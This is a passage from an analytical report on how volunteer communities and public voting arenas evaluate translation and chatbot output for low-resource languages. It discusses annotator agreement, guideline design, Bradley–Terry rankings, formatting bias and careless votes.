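| Direction | Mean adequacy | Adequacy kappa | Mean fluency | Fluency kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Turkish | 2.97 | 0.33 | 3.20 | 0.12 |
| Turkish to English | 2.95 | 0.45 | 3.18 | 0.40 |
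| English to Uzbek | 2.77 | 0.18 | 2.93 | 0.28 |
| Uzbek to English | 3.05 | 0.28 | 3.19 | 0.29 |
| Bashkir to Russian | 2.74 | 0.58 | 3.34 | 0.63 |
| Russian to Bashkir | 2.81 | 0.27 | 3.06 | 0.19 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.1 on either side of each kappa. For the fluency of English–Turkish translations, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the annotators agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

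The correction for chance may partly explain the low kappa. The averages are close to 3 on a four-point scale, and if both annotators gave nearly everything a 3 or a 4, they would often agree by chance.

The labels also leave room for interpretation. In one Bashkir sentence, Karen Pence refuses to kiss her husband, but in the model's Russian translation she refuses his death. According to the published comment, the mistake changes the meaning completely, yet the adequacy score is 2 ("little") rather than 1 ("none"). Another annotator might reasonably choose 3 because most of the sentence is preserved. The instructions would need a rule for a single wrong word that reverses or destroys the main point.

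Annotators agreed more when the output was in English or Russian. Kappa averaged 0.44 for both adequacy and fluency there, but only 0.26 for adequacy and 0.20 for fluency when the output was in a Turkic language. This is discouraging because developers most need the community to judge the Turkic output. Unsettled norms could make it harder to agree on what reads naturally in Uzbek, which is written in more than one alphabet, but Turkish has the lowest fluency kappa despite having had a standard Latin spelling for decades. With only two annotators per direction, the pattern may reflect the individual annotators as much as the languages.

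The averages still have some use despite these figures, because random differences between annotators partly cancel out over 200 sentences. A consistent difference in severity remains in the averages, however, and a developer who wants to know which individual sentences are bad could not rely on either annotator alone.

### Practice, discussion and a simpler error scheme

Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023), in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, gave evaluators much more help. They collected judgments on thirteen language pairs, mostly from English into African languages such as Hausa, Luo and Twi, to train and test AfriCOMET, an automatic metric.

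The researchers considered using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), but found during training that evaluators without expertise had difficulty learning the full scheme. They also had doubts about using direct assessment alone, because crowd workers' scores for high-quality systems had been inconsistent in earlier research. They therefore combined a short list of errors with a score.

Evaluators judged adequacy and fluency separately. For adequacy, they saw the source and the translation, and highlighted anything the system had added, omitted, mistranslated or left untranslated. They then scored how much of the meaning the translation preserved, from 0 to 100. For fluency, they saw only the translation, highlighted grammar, spelling and typography errors and unintelligible passages, and then gave a second score. The guidelines described the scores 0, 34, 67 and 100 on each scale. For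 adequacy, 0 meant that the translation preserved none of the meaning, and 100 meant that it preserved the meaning perfectly.

Given the smooth translation that says "before meals" instead of "after meals", the evaluator would mark "before" as a mistranslation and lower the adequacy score, but she could still give 100 for fluency. She would have to decide for herself how much to lower the adequacy score for one wrong word.

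At least two bilingual native speakers judged each translation. All had a bachelor's degree or higher, which made the group more selective than Masakhane's open membership. Each evaluator first judged 20 practice examples, and then the organisers led a discussion of inconsistent scores.

During the practice round, evaluators found that the chosen system's French and Swahili translations were almost free of errors, so the organisers switched to a weaker system for those two languages. Otherwise the evaluators would have spent hours checking translations with few errors, and the data would have been of little use for training a metric to recognise mistakes.

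Even after practice, some people gave low scores without highlighting any error, so nobody could tell what they objected to. Wang and colleagues left out translations that scored below 80 with no error marked when they compared scores with error counts. In the remaining data, translations with more errors tended to get lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.79 for adequacy and −0.69 for fluency. Leaving out the unexplained low scores makes the relationship look stronger than it was, but the correlations are still reasonable evidence that most evaluators connected their scores to specific faults.

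Simplifying the scheme did not solve the shortage of evaluators. Wang and colleagues had selected their sentences using translation scores for 21 language pairs, but had enough evaluators for only 13. Assigning fewer people to each pair would have preserved coverage but could have made the ratings less reliable. An earlier WMT dataset had covered 46 African language pairs and eight systems, but they doubted its reliability because it used only 99 source sentences and had one annotator per translation.

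### What happens when organisers discard disagreements

Wang and colleagues removed translations whose scores differed by more than 34 points, about one step on the scale. To measure agreement, they then picked one evaluator's score at random for each translation and compared it with the average of the others. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.797 for adequacy and 0.748 for fluency. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so they are not comparable with the Turkic project's kappas.

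Removing the largest disagreements first also raises the correlation. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two people ignore the translations and pick scores from 0 to 100 at random, each equally likely. Their scores have a correlation of zero. If the organiser deletes every item on which they differ by more than 34 points, the correlation among the remaining items is about 0.75, because only pairs of similar scores are left.

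The link between errors and scores indicates that AfriMTE's evaluators were not guessing. But under this rule, a correlation of 0.75 or 0.80 is weak evidence of consistent judgment, though the size of the effect depends on how real scores are spread. The share of items removed would be more informative, because the two random scorers would lose 44% of their items, while careful evaluators should lose far fewer. Organisers can avoid the problem by calculating agreement on all the judgments before cleaning the data.

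Discarding items may make sense when the aim is to train a metric, which needs a clear target score for each translation. It is riskier when the aim is to find out how speakers receive a model's output. Some discarded items may reflect an evaluator's careless mistakes, but others may use a word that is normal in one region and baffling in another, which developers especially need to know about.

### Thousands of volunteers and uneven review

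AfriMTE's practice and discussion suited a fairly small group. The Aya project had to manage far more volunteers. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, led it in 2023 and 2024. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and 204,114 items in 65 languages. Each item pairs a prompt, such as a question, with an answer.

Volunteers mostly wrote new material for training language models, but they also rated and edited existing items, including each other's work and machine translations into their languages. The final dataset has 43,641 edited versions of volunteers' items and 7,757 edited machine translations. This editing resembles Masakhane's post-editing, but the organisers wanted better training material and did not calculate HTER.

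Aya gave volunteers written guidelines and examples, but it set no quota and required no knowledge of AI. It collected about 68 items per registered user, similar to the roughly 64 to 68 corrections per volunteer at Masakhane. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed and Aya's volunteers had months, while Masakhane's had ten days. Most Aya volunteers did not stay that long, and on average they contributed on five days.

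Examples alone did not prevent misunderstandings. One person submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Arabic in which the prompt was an extract from a text and the answer was its continuation, but the prompt had no instruction to continue the text. A short practice round with feedback, like AfriMTE's, would probably have caught the mistake after a few items.

Aya relied on peer review instead. Volunteers rated the work of others in the same language, and each person's average rating appeared as a quality score on a public leaderboard. The organisers introduced this score halfway through the project. They also urged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. The number of contributions rose and the answers became markedly longer. The organisers had no comparison group, so they could not separate the effect of the score from that of the advice or other changes in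 the project.

Singh and colleagues wanted longer answers, but the correlation between an item's length and its approval by reviewers was only 0.27 in their data, so length is a poor substitute for quality. The points system also favoured changes. Volunteers earned one point for rating an item, another for editing the prompt and a third for editing the answer, so a volunteer who correctly left an item unchanged earned only one of three possible points. If organisers used the same system to evaluate a model by post-editing, it would encourage unnecessary corrections and make the model look worse.

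Contributions were very uneven. Malagasy had 14,597 items and Kurdish had 79. The median language had 15 annotators, but in 12 languages five or fewer people produced everything. In Zulu and Sindhi, one person did all the writing and editing that reached the dataset, so no one else had improved any of it. Peer review works best in languages that already have many volunteers, and mistakes in the others can easily go unnoticed.

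Outside events also affected turnout. Thirty-five motivated volunteers started on Burmese but withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar. As in the 2020 evaluation, some volunteers involved their families. More than one worked alongside grandparents, which probably widened the range of expressions in the data. A record of who contributed what would also have let researchers study differences between generations.

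### A published rubric for Oshiwambo

The most detailed plan for using volunteers is still untested. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, September 2026) describes a planned test set for translation between English and Oshiwambo in two written forms, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama. More than a million people in Namibia and Angola speak Oshiwambo, and Küpers found no published translation benchmark for it. The full set will have 600 English items, with reference translations by two paid translators. Volunteers will judge the output for 50 of the items.

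Five to ten native speakers per dialect will rate each translation. They will come from about 40 volunteers around Ongiini AI, a free assistant that Namibians can use through WhatsApp. The panel is larger than the Turkic evaluation's two annotators per direction, which should let organisers tell one unusual rater from a real division among speakers.

Küpers has already published the rubric, which describes all five scores for adequacy and fluency. Raters will receive an example of each before they begin. For adequacy, a 4 means the translation loses or shifts minor information, a 3 means it keeps the core meaning but loses or distorts significant information, and a 2 means major elements are wrong. These descriptions are more helpful than "most" and "little", but a rater who sees the error in the before-meals translation as one small word could still give it a 4, while a nurse could give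 it a 2. Including an example of this kind would help raters more than adding to the descriptions.

Raters will see the translations in random order and will not know which model produced each one. Each session will include five to ten translations that the organisers already consider good or bad. If a rater's scores for these are far enough off, the organisers can exclude that person's ratings. This is a better test of carelessness than removing ratings that differ from other people's. The examples must be clear-cut, because if a "bad" translation merely uses a regional word, the organisers could exclude a competent speaker from that region.

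When ratings differ by two points or more, an external academic will decide, and the organisers will publish notes on the decision. The organisers will measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but can handle more than two raters and missing scores. It matters that they calculate alpha before the academic settles the disagreements. They plan to report one figure for the volunteers alone and, if any academics take part as raters, another for both groups together.

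Küpers acknowledges that the volunteers are supporters of the project, so they are not a neutral sample. Hiding the models' names should prevent favouritism, but it can't make the group representative. People who already use an AI assistant may be younger, more urban or more tolerant of awkward phrasing than other speakers. The organisers intend to publish the raters' regions, age bands and professions, so readers can at least see which groups are missing.

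The workload could also be a problem. The plan does not specify how many models the volunteers will judge. If they judged ten, each person who rated every item would read 500 translations and give 1,000 scores. At a minute per translation, this would take more than eight hours. Küpers expects the first round to finish in the first quarter of 2027.

### Instructions for agreement and instructions for variety

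Guidelines are most useful when organisers have decided whether everyone should apply the same standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, people apply the organisers' written standard even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and the organisers record disagreements as findings.

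The researchers tested the distinction with 60 people and 200 tweets. They randomly assigned the people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled every tweet as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinion, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
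|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

This is good evidence that detailed instructions can make judgments more uniform, because the groups were randomly assigned and labelled the same material. A short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions, and people in the two groups tended to disagree about the same tweets. Adding a sentence or two to a rating scale may therefore not give evaluators a shared standard.

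The size of the improvement may not carry over to translation. Labelling a tweet as hateful or not is simpler than locating an error or scoring a sentence on a 100-point scale, and the experiment did not involve low-resource languages. It also measured agreement rather than correctness. If a guideline required Igbo evaluators to mark every word from outside one dialect as an error, they might agree perfectly while rejecting output that millions of people understand.

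Leaving out guidelines does not automatically produce a useful record of how people differ, either. Röttger and colleagues note that getting representative opinions on each item would require dozens or even hundreds of people from the relevant population. They also warn that when organisers do not choose between the approaches, the data may neither follow one standard nor show the range of opinion. Masakhane's 2020 evaluation is a clear example, since it had no instructions and only one set of corrections for most texts.

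Prescriptive rules are usually more realistic for a community with only two or three evaluators, and they need not cover everything. An organiser can require evaluators to mark omissions and changes of meaning, specify which spellings to accept, and tell them not to mark understandable words from other dialects as errors. Evaluators can then say separately whether the text sounds natural to them and which region they come from. Dialect preferences would then not count as translation errors, but the organiser would still know that some speakers dislike the wording.

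Someone still has to choose the rules, and Röttger and colleagues point out that this process can disregard minority views if the people concerned have no part in it. In Aya, volunteers challenged the coordinators over what counted as a language and what as a dialect. Similar discussions before an evaluation could keep a few organisers from accidentally making their own dialect the standard. Publishing the guidelines lets other speakers object too.

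### Faults in published guidelines

Most researchers do not appear to publish their evaluation guidelines. In *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024) searched 3,233 papers from three major language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2022. Of the 677 papers that involved human evaluation, they found guidelines in 202 (29.84%). The true share may be somewhat higher, because they searched by keyword and kept only guidelines for evaluating generated text, while the 677 papers seem to have included other tasks.

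The 202 papers contained 227 sets of guidelines. Two students trained for the task checked each set for faults, and a third settled disagreements. They found at least one fault in 175 sets (77.09%). The most common faults were unclear task definitions and unclear rating criteria. Others included missing instructions for unusual cases, wording that favoured one result, and assumed knowledge of a tool or concept. The students' agreement (a kappa of 0.72) indicates that the faults were fairly easy to recognise.

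Ruan and colleagues did not test whether faulty guidelines led to worse ratings, so the 77% does not mean that three-quarters of the evaluations were unreliable. A first-time volunteer is less likely than an experienced linguist to know what "fluency" means without a definition, so missing definitions are a more serious fault in community evaluation.

Longer guidelines are not necessarily better. Ruan and colleagues also counted unnecessarily complicated or rigid instructions as a fault, and AfriMTE's experience with full MQM supports that. For comparison, they had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, write guidelines. These had faults less often than the guidelines in the papers, but more than half still had at least one, and they tended to be more rigid. The researchers suggested having a model write a first draft and people revise it. In a low-resource language, a fluent speaker would have to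 check every example during the revision, because all the evaluators would learn to accept any mistake in an example of a perfect translation.

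## Public voting sites: turnout, volume and the quality of votes

Voting sites, or arenas, require much less from participants than projects with rubrics and practice rounds, so organisers can open them to anyone who speaks the language. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) at the University of the Basque Country reported on an arena in which about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes in 14 days. They call it the largest human evaluation for a low-resource language up to that time in their paper, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*.

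### Two weeks of voting in Basque

Basque ranks about 50th among the languages in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, with roughly a thousandth as much text as English. It is still far better resourced than Fon or Dendi, with official status in northern Spain, public language examinations and a university group that builds models.

That group ran the arena to find out how best to adapt Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, to Basque. Voters compared 21 chatbots: a small version of Llama 3.1, 17 variants that the group trained from it in different ways, one larger adapted model, and two commercial models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

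The short written instructions told participants to send a question or command, such as a request for a potato omelette recipe, and to read both answers. Participants then voted separately on the quality of the content and of the Basque, choosing A, B or a tie for each. If the two votes contradicted each other, the site showed a third question about overall quality. Before submitting, participants could continue the conversation and change their votes based on later answers.

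The instructions did not define either kind of quality. They contained the line "We want your OPINION", followed by a request to play fair. Röttger and colleagues call this approach descriptive annotation, and it suits a site meant to find out what speakers like. But a tie could mean that both answers were good or that both were bad, and voters had to decide for themselves whether a borrowed Spanish word counted as bad Basque.

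The organisers told every chatbot to answer in formal, standard Basque, so voters should rarely have had to choose between dialects, a problem that had troubled the Igbo evaluators in 2020. The instruction also means that the results don't show how well the chatbots could write informal or dialectal Basque.

Anyone aged 14 or over who spoke Basque could vote, whatever their level. Participants had to give their level of education and proficiency in Basque. Most had a bachelor's degree or higher, most reported a high or native level of Basque, and these groups cast most of the votes. They were probably good at noticing bad grammar, but their preferences may not match those of school pupils or learners, who might want simpler answers. Sainz and colleagues do not report the participants' ages, regions or dialects.

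The Basque arena averaged about eight votes per person, compared with about 64 corrections per volunteer in Masakhane's 2020 evaluation. A vote takes less work than a correction, and the arena had about 150 times as many people.

### Prizes and dishonest voters

Participants earned raffle numbers, and the organisers based the prizes on how active people were. Sainz and colleagues say that this increased participation but also attracted dishonest users who voted as much as possible to win. The organisers used automatic rules and manual review to look for such users, and banned those they found. They had also warned everyone that they would check control answers and exclude from the raffle anyone who got them wrong.

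A prize for activity has the same weakness as the points system in the Aya project. It rewards a careful vote and a random click equally, and a random click is quicker. Excluding cheats from the raffle gives people a reason to be careful only to the extent that they expect cheating to be caught.

The arena is weak evidence of how much prizes raise turnout, because it had no period or group without them. People may have taken part mainly because they wanted better chatbots in Basque. Researchers have tested payment more directly in experiments. Sainz and colleagues do not report how many people they banned, how many votes they discarded or whether these bans and removals changed the ranking, so other organisers cannot tell how seriously cheating threatened the results.

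### How votes become a ranking

The simplest ranking would count each chatbot's wins, but a chatbot that happened to face weak opponents would then look better than it was. The Bradley–Terry model takes the opponents into account. It gives each chatbot a strength, θ (theta), and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

If the strengths are equal, each chatbot has a 50% chance. Software searches for the set of strengths that makes the votes people actually cast most probable. Adding the same number to every θ would leave all the chances unchanged, so Sainz and colleagues fix the average θ at zero. They then convert strengths to more readable numbers:

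score = 400θ + 1000

An average chatbot therefore scores 1000. A chatbot that leads another by 100 points has a θ that is 0.25 higher and wins about 56% of comparisons between the two.

For example, suppose people prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons, and B to C in 60%. The difference in θ is 0.405 each time, so the scores are about 1162 for A, 1000 for B and 838 for C. The model predicts that A would beat C in 69% of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them. This is useful for the Basque arena, where 21 chatbots make 210 possible pairs and the average was only 61 votes per pair.

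Points from different arenas are not comparable. The French arena compar:IA multiplies θ by about 174, following the convention of the Elo ratings used in chess, and on its scale a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Sainz and colleagues describe their scores as consistent with Elo, but the formula they print is not. If their software used the usual Elo scale, the gaps between the Basque chatbots represent stronger preferences than the formula implies, though the ranking is the same either way. Sainz and colleagues also published the share of wins for every pair, which is safer to use than converted points.

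Bradley–Terry assumes that preferences form a single order, so that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 80% to 20%, so their majority preferences form a single order. Spanish speakers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by the same margins. If each pair received the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry would give the three models equal scores among Spanish speakers and predict an even split in every contest, although the actual split in each is 80% to 20%.

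A combined ranking can also hide a group that disagrees with the majority. When Khalaf and colleagues divided votes from LMArena, a large international voting site, by the language of the question, the strongest model overall left a substantial performance gap for some languages. A ranking for a low-resource language could similarly hide the preferences of a regional minority, and organisers who do not record where voters come from could not detect this.

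Small differences in rank may not reflect any difference in quality. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of one model to the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the scores were consistent with the models being identical, but a reader who saw only the ranks would have thought one copy clearly better.

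### What the Basque voters preferred

The table gives the scores of six of the 21 chatbots.

| Chatbot | Overall | Content | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1188 | 1183 | 1093 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1153 | 1150 | 1082 |
| Large Llama adapted to Basque | 1141 | 1127 | 1083 |
| Best small Llama adapted to Basque | 1050 | 1047 | 1038 |
| Small Llama trained further on Basque text only | 942 | 935 | 974 |
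| Original small Llama | 722 | 766 | 783 |

GPT-4o, one of the best commercial models of the time, came first on content, 56 points ahead of the large Basque model built by a university group, but the gap on language was only 10 points. The 90% confidence intervals extend 10 to 13 points on either side of the top three language scores, so it is unclear from the votes which of the three wrote the best Basque.

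The language and content scores cannot be compared directly, because each column has its own average of 1000 and a score measures only how a chatbot did against the others. GPT-4o's lower language score therefore does not mean that its Basque was worse than its content. The language scores are closer together throughout, with 310 points between first and last, compared with 417 for content. Ties may explain part of this. If two chatbots both write correct Basque, a voter has little reason to prefer either, whereas one answer will often be more useful than the other.

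Voters' separate choices on content and language produced rankings that differed less than one might expect, by at most five places for any chatbot. Models that learn Basque well may also answer better in it, or people who liked an answer may have given it both votes without considering the language separately. Either explanation would produce similar rankings, so an organiser who needs an independent judgment of the language could show some voters the answer without the question.

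The votes showed a difference between models that barely appeared in automatic tests. One small model was trained further on ordinary Basque text, and three others were also trained on examples of requests with answers. The examples raised the overall score from the votes from 942 to between 1038 and 1050, but average accuracy on 14 Basque benchmarks rose only from 62.7% to about 64%. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can do well on them without being able to write a helpful reply.

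Across the chatbots, however, average benchmark results agreed well with votes, with rank correlations above 0.80 for content, language and overall quality. The correlation was especially high for several tests that people had written in Basque instead of translating from English. On average, results on Spanish benchmarks did not correlate with the votes. Sainz and colleagues suggest that Basque benchmarks could replace some human evaluation, but this depends on wider evidence about automatic scores.

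The correlation partly reflects how much the chatbots differed in quality. Any reasonable test would rank the original small Llama below GPT-4o. The two methods gave different results for the strongest chatbots, which are the ones a developer is more likely to need help choosing between. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every benchmark used to test both, but voters preferred GPT-4o.

### A national arena and the size of a community

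The French government's arena, compar:IA, gives an idea of what it takes to keep people voting after a two-week campaign, although French is not a low-resource language. The Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened the site to the public in October 2024. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French.

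Visitors do not need an account. They tick a box to consent to the reuse of their data and can then start typing. The site offers no payment, badges or user rankings, but it gives people free access to about a hundred models. After voting, they learn which two models they compared and roughly how much energy the answers used.

The state also supplies a large audience. Teachers use compar:IA in schools and universities, and more than 1,400 people have registered for materials to run workshops with it. Pix, a national platform for digital skills, has added the site to its AI course, and the team expected this to bring more than 1.5 million students to the arena in 2026. Technology companies at first donated computing credits to run the models, but the project now pays for the answers itself.

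Even so, compar:IA averaged only about 500 votes a day over its first 16 months, while the Basque arena averaged more than 900. A short campaign with prizes in a small language community can evidently collect votes faster than a permanent site in a large one. The permanent site has the advantage of still collecting votes as new models appear.

Because voters do not have accounts, Termignon and colleagues do not know their ages, occupations, education or regions, and so cannot correct for over- or underrepresented groups. They think users are more interested in AI than the general public, and that recruitment through schools has added to the imbalance. Latin was the ninth most common prompt language, ahead of Portuguese, probably because of homework. Users also know that the project may publish what they write, which probably discourages questions about their work or health.

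Allowing people to type in any language did little by itself to bring in speakers of small languages. Danish had 1,240 prompts and Portuguese, in tenth place, had 234. No regional language of France made the top ten, so the site recorded fewer than 234 prompts each in Breton, Occitan and Basque, although software may have mistaken some prompts in these languages for other languages.

The team therefore began adapting the interface for particular languages in November 2025, with Denmark as the first partner country. It aims for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. The first languages are European ones with less evaluation data than French. Danish speakers also have a state, schools and universities that can promote a site in their language, whereas speakers of Dendi generally do not.

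Many communities have too few speakers to reach such targets easily. compar:IA's 300,000 visitors equal about 0.4% of the population of France. If the same share of Fon's 2.2 million speakers visited a similar site and voted at the same rate, they would cast about 8,000 votes. Dendi speakers would cast fewer than 1,000. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume the same internet access and publicity as in France.

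Fewer than 1,000 votes can still be enough to detect a large difference between models. If 60% of speakers prefer one of two models, an organiser needs about 200 votes for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level, assuming no ties and one vote per person. If only 53% prefer it, the organiser needs about 2,200. A Dendi arena could therefore compare three models that differ clearly, but it would be pointless to enter 21 or to try to separate the best two.

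### Bold type, length and vocabulary

Collecting many votes reduces the effect of chance but does not ensure that people vote for the right reasons. An answer with neat headings and key words in bold may win because it is clearer, or because it looks competent to someone who has barely read it.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined how the presentation of answers related to winning in 137,293 French votes from compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. They left out ties and measured each answer as it stood when the person voted. They estimated the relationship by adding differences in presentation to a Bradley–Terry model, which accounted for each chatbot's overall strength.

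The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning changed when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer, measured on the differences between answers. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The last column converts the final estimate into the answer's chance of winning a contest that would otherwise be even.

| Feature | Change in odds, formatting features only | Change in odds, all features together | Chance of winning |
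|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | – | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | – | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

The researchers measured vocabulary as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, so that long answers would not score lower for repeating more words. The estimates for formatting fell when they added length and language to the analysis, because long answers also tend to have more bold text and lists. They could not fully separate features that usually occur together using these data.

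Each advantage is small in a single vote, but many chatbots are so close that it can change their ranks. When the model included all the features, 36 of 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places. compar:IA's public ranking adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, this adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because a good answer to a complicated question may need headings and more words, and removing their effect would then penalise a chatbot for being helpful. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of capability that did not involve voting. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though none of the changes was statistically clear. They recommend publishing both rankings, which seems sensible until someone runs an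 experiment that changes the formatting but not the words.

Bold text had less effect on votes in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3.1% after two or more. The figures for vocabulary were similar, at 16.2% and 13.7%. People who have seen more of a chatbot may pay less attention to its formatting. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or more patience.

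These effects may be different in a low-resource language. Where a model makes obvious grammatical mistakes, voters can judge answers by their grammar rather than by bold type. The vocabulary measure would need adapting for Basque, because nouns take many endings and the software would count each form as a different word. Sainz and colleagues published their votes, so other researchers could repeat the analysis, but with about a tenth as many votes, the margins of error would be roughly three times as wide.

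Formatting may matter less for translation. In the 2,451 French votes that appeared to concern translation, answers with more bold text had no detectable advantage. The researchers sorted the questions with simple keyword rules, so this result is tentative.

### Why careless votes are hard to find

Some people vote without reading. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated the effects in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They took 55,000 votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced a percentage of the votes with random ones. They tracked three models that are now long out of date.

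| Model | Original rank | With 1% random votes | With 5% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of votes were random, two of the three models moved by five places. The second model fell two places at 5% but rose above its original rank at 10%, so luck caused much of the movement. The three models' ranks were already less certain because together they took part in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons. The simulation is good evidence that ranks in the middle of a crowded table are fragile. It does not show how much harm careless voters do in practice, because nobody knows what share of real votes they cast.

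A short calculation helps to separate luck from lasting damage. If a share *r* of the votes is random, with no ties, then

observed preference = (1 − *r*) × honest preference + *r*/2

Random votes make chatbots look more alike. If 10% of votes are random, a chatbot that wins 70% of the honest votes gets 68% overall, and one that wins 53% gets 52.7%. If the random votes fall evenly on all chatbots, they do not reverse the order in the long run, but the organiser needs more votes to see the same difference. The number needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*)², where *r* is the share of votes that are random. That is about 23% more votes if a tenth are random, and about twice as many if 30% are.

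Careless votes do more harm when they favour one kind of answer than when they are random. If people who do not read the answers tend to choose the longer or more colourful one, their votes will raise some chatbots' rankings however many people take part. Voters on compar:IA at least show no sign of favouring one side of the screen, since the answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time.

Careless votes are difficult to remove because a single one often looks the same as an honest one. When two answers are equally good, careful readers and random clickers both split evenly between them. If a tenth of all votes are random, then so are a tenth of the votes for each answer, and nobody can tell from the choice alone whether a vote was careless.

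Random votes are easier to identify when one answer is plainly better. If 95% of careful readers would choose that answer and a tenth of all votes are random, just over half of the votes for the worse answer are random. An organiser who deleted every vote for the worse answer would still discard almost as many honest votes as random ones.

Disagreement with other voters is not a reliable sign of carelessness either. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who were keen on language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students judged answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five criteria, including reasoning and writing style. Kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, so they sometimes agreed less often than expected by chance. An arena that excluded everyone who disagreed with the majority on such questions would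 lose many conscientious voters.

### Defences and their results

Control questions avoid some of this difficulty because the organiser chooses pairs with an obvious answer. Someone who picks at random among A, B and a tie has a one in three chance of passing one control and a one in 27 chance of passing three. But the average Basque participant cast only about eight votes, so three controls per person would have taken up a large share of the votes. Controls also catch only people careless enough to miss an obvious difference.

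Zhao and colleagues suggest judging voters on their record. People who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so an organiser could compare each person's ranking of the models with everyone else's. To do this, a site needs to recognise returning voters and have many votes from each. compar:IA's published data has no user identifiers, and eight votes would be too few to rank the 21 chatbots in the Basque arena. The method would work better in a small community project where twenty people each compared the same three models fifty times.

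People may also vote dishonestly to promote a particular model, and common checks against automated voting do not reliably stop them. All these sites hide the models' names until after the vote, but this mainly protects against favouritism by honest voters.

Removing prizes takes away one reason to vote quickly. compar:IA gives no rewards, yet Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may not read both answers or may judge them by length and tone. Users who come for free chatbot access may have no interest in voting.

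None of these projects measured how many careless votes its defences removed or missed. There is some indirect evidence that careless voters did not overwhelm the Basque results. Purely random voting would have left all the chatbots with ratings close to 1000, and those ratings would not have matched the benchmarks. Individual French votes are hard to predict. The model that Zilinskas and colleagues fitted to them included the strength of each chatbot and all the features of presentation, but it picked the winner in only 64% of those same votes. Differences in taste and in the questions must account for much of the rest, and carelessness for an unknown part.

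### A selected group in Poland

*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models that six Polish research institutions built with government funding. The developers used an arena with a selected group of native speakers. Polish, like French, has far more text than the languages in most community evaluations, but a small group could copy the procedure.

Each evaluator prepared a small, varied set of tasks to test the models' knowledge of Polish language and culture. After comparing two answers, evaluators had to give reasons for their choice. They could cite factual correctness, correct language, length or style of presentation, or write in their own reason.

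Zhao and colleagues recommend asking for reasons because it encourages people to think and makes careless votes easier to recognise. In Poland the procedure also helped the developers identify faults. Evaluators noticed that the models carried over habits from English. In emails, for example, the main text was correct Polish, but the greeting and closing followed English conventions and used literal translations that no Polish speaker would write. Punctuation and formatting had similar faults.

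A public vote could easily miss an awkward translated phrase. If both models closed an email with it, voters would have no reason to prefer either, and the ranking would not change however many people voted. If one model avoided the phrase and won, the developers would still not learn why. For a team that is still improving its model, a few dozen comparisons with explanations may be more useful than thousands of votes without them.

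The evaluation is limited because the evaluators chose their own tasks. People who set out to test a model's Polish will ask about proverbs and formal letters more often than ordinary users do, and a group selected by the developers may share their idea of good Polish. Kocoń and colleagues used the results as one of several indicators when deciding which versions to release, but they do not report how many evaluators took part, how many comparisons the evaluators made or how often they agreed.

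## Experiments on pay and personal ties

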